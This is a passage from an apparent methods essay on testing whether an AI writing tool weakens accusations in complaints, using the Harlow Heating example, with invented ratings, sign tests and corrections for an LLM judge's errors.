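Hedges can also affect a judge's answers to questions that aren't about certainty. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers as written, but only 48% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". Human judges did not show this bias. The larger Llama 3 70B dropped only from 95% to 92%, and current models may do better. But a judge with this bias might give the hedged Harlow rewrite a lower score for severity as well as certainty. Researchers can check for this by adding a hedge to a passage and seeing whether its severity score changes.

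Counting boosters (words that express certainty) can't replace having a judge assess what each sentence means. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) used a word list to flag 547 sentences as highly certain, but a language model classed 223 of them as hedged or neutral. One speaker said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", and the word list counted this as emphatic.

### Source texts and comparisons

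The test set should express the same accusation at several strengths, such as "Harlow may have known", "Harlow probably knew" and "Harlow knew", and include praise and neutral statements for comparison. If every source text is a furious complaint, a tool that pulls all writing towards a moderate tone will seem only to weaken claims, when it would also strengthen mild ones.

Two comparisons help to explain any weakening. The first uses the same tool but asks it to fix only the grammar, which shows how much of the weakening comes from the request to improve the text. The second gives professional editors the same texts and the same request as the tool, without telling them what the study is about. Raters should see the editors' versions mixed in with the tool's. Anyone who polishes a text may soften it a little, so the case against the tool is stronger if it softens the texts more than the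 editors do.

When testing a commercial product, researchers should use the menu options that customers see, run each text several times, and record the date, since the product may change.

### Separating tone from substance

Readers may blame Harlow less after an edit because the accusation is weaker, or only because the text sounds calmer. A study could separate these effects by using an angrier complaint and including a version edited by hand for tone alone.

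| Version | Text | Average blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Harlow Heating knew the damn heater was faulty, sold it anyway and killed two tenants!!! Disgraceful!!! | 80 |
| Tone-only version | Harlow Heating knew that the heater was faulty, nevertheless sold it, and killed two tenants. This was disgraceful. | 74 |
| Tool's rewrite | Harlow Heating may have known that the heater had performance issues. Following its sale, two tenants lost their lives, which is regrettable. | 55 |

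In these invented ratings, blame falls 25 points, from 80 for the source text to 55 for the rewrite. The tone-only version is rated 74, so about a quarter of the fall (80 − 74 = 6 points) goes with tone and three-quarters (74 − 55 = 19 points) with substance.

The subtraction works only if the tone-only version makes the same claims as the source text and is as calm as the rewrite. Annotators can check the claims with the four tests from linguistic theory. If the rewrite is calmer than the tone-only version, some of the 19 points are due to tone. A separate group of raters could score those two versions for anger and formality to check that they match.

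The readers of each version must also be comparable, so researchers should assign readers to versions at random and show each person only one. Someone who reads all three will notice what has changed and may rate the difference instead of the text.

A less obvious assumption is that tone has the same effect whatever the text claims. A fourth version can test this by pairing the rewrite's weaker claims with the source's angry tone. Suppose readers give it 63. Weakening the claims while keeping the anger then lowers the score by 80 − 63 = 17 points, and calming the tone of the weakened version lowers it by another 63 − 55 = 8. Tone would account for 6 to 8 points and substance for 17 to 19, depending on which the researcher changes first. A much wider range would mean that the two effects depend on each other and that no single split is correct.

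Detecting the smaller effect also requires a larger sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and 100 people read each version, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 5.5 points. The 19-point difference would clearly exceed that margin, but the 6-point difference would barely exceed it.

A change in tone alone may still matter to the writer. Readers can reasonably take anger as a sign of how much harm someone suffered, so a calmer complaint may have less influence even if it keeps every claim. Researchers also need to decide in advance how to treat the disputed "Disgraceful!" The tone-only version above keeps this verdict and drops the exclamation marks. If that version dropped the verdict too, any effect of losing it would be counted as an effect of tone, so a researcher who wants to measure that effect should test a separate version without the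 verdict.

### Counting direction

Suppose raters compare 100 source texts with one rewrite of each, and find that 30 rewrites are weaker, 10 are stronger and 60 are equally strong. The tool changed the strength of 40% of the texts, and the net weakening is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Both figures belong in the results because weaker and stronger rewrites cancel out in the net figure.

A sign test checks whether the imbalance could be luck. It leaves out the 60 unchanged texts and gives the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10. Getting 30 or more heads has a probability of about 0.0011, as does getting 30 or more tails, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the net weakening runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

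The sign test treats the 100 results as independent. If the researcher had instead run 20 complaints five times each, one unusual complaint could account for several of the 30 weaker rewrites, and the p-value would be too small. Averaging the runs for each complaint before testing solves this. The test also gives slight and severe changes equal weight.

If a model judge does the counting, its errors can distort the balance. Suppose it makes them at the rates that Belem and colleagues measured for their judge on scientific findings. It would catch 99% of real decreases and 91% of real increases, and among unchanged pairs it would wrongly report a decrease in 4% and an increase in 9%. Let w, s and u be the true numbers of weaker, stronger and unchanged rewrites:

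> 0.99w + 0.04u = 30
>
> 0.91s + 0.09u = 10
>
> w + s + u = 100

Solving gives about 28 weaker, 4 stronger and 68 unchanged, a net weakening of about 23 points instead of 20. The judge's errors would have caused most of the apparent strengthening. Its error rates were measured on only 100 pairs of each kind and may not hold for complaints, so a study should measure its own.

If human editors weakened 25 of the same texts and strengthened 8, their net weakening would be 17 points. The tool's net weakening would still be statistically different from zero, but it would be only 3 points more than the editors'.

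### When a weaker claim is better

None of these figures shows whether a claim deserved its original strength. Kaliutau cites a study by Sumner and colleagues of news about correlational health research. When a university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Toning down the overstated releases would have weakened their claims but probably improved the news. It would probably also improve a complaint that states a rumour as fact, particularly if the complaint names a firm that could sue.

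A test of justified weakening has to include the writer's evidence in the text, because the tool can't judge whether "Harlow knew" is supported without it. Half of the complaints could quote an internal memo about the fault before stating that Harlow knew. The other half could make the same statement after repeating something a neighbour had heard. If the tool weakens the accusation in 40% of the rumour complaints and 10% of the memo complaints, it is responding to the evidence. If it weakens 25% of each, it is softening accusations regardless of the evidence, even though some of those edits happen to be justified.

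Instead of softening "knew", the tool could leave it in place and warn the writer that the sentence accuses a named firm without proof. The writer may have proof that isn't in the text, or may prefer to delete the accusation, since a hedge doesn't always protect against a libel claim. Raters should therefore record whether the tool pointed out each change. The main measure of harm should be how often the tool weakens a claim in the memo complaints without telling the writer, because the writer had grounds for the stronger claim and might send the weaker one without noticing.
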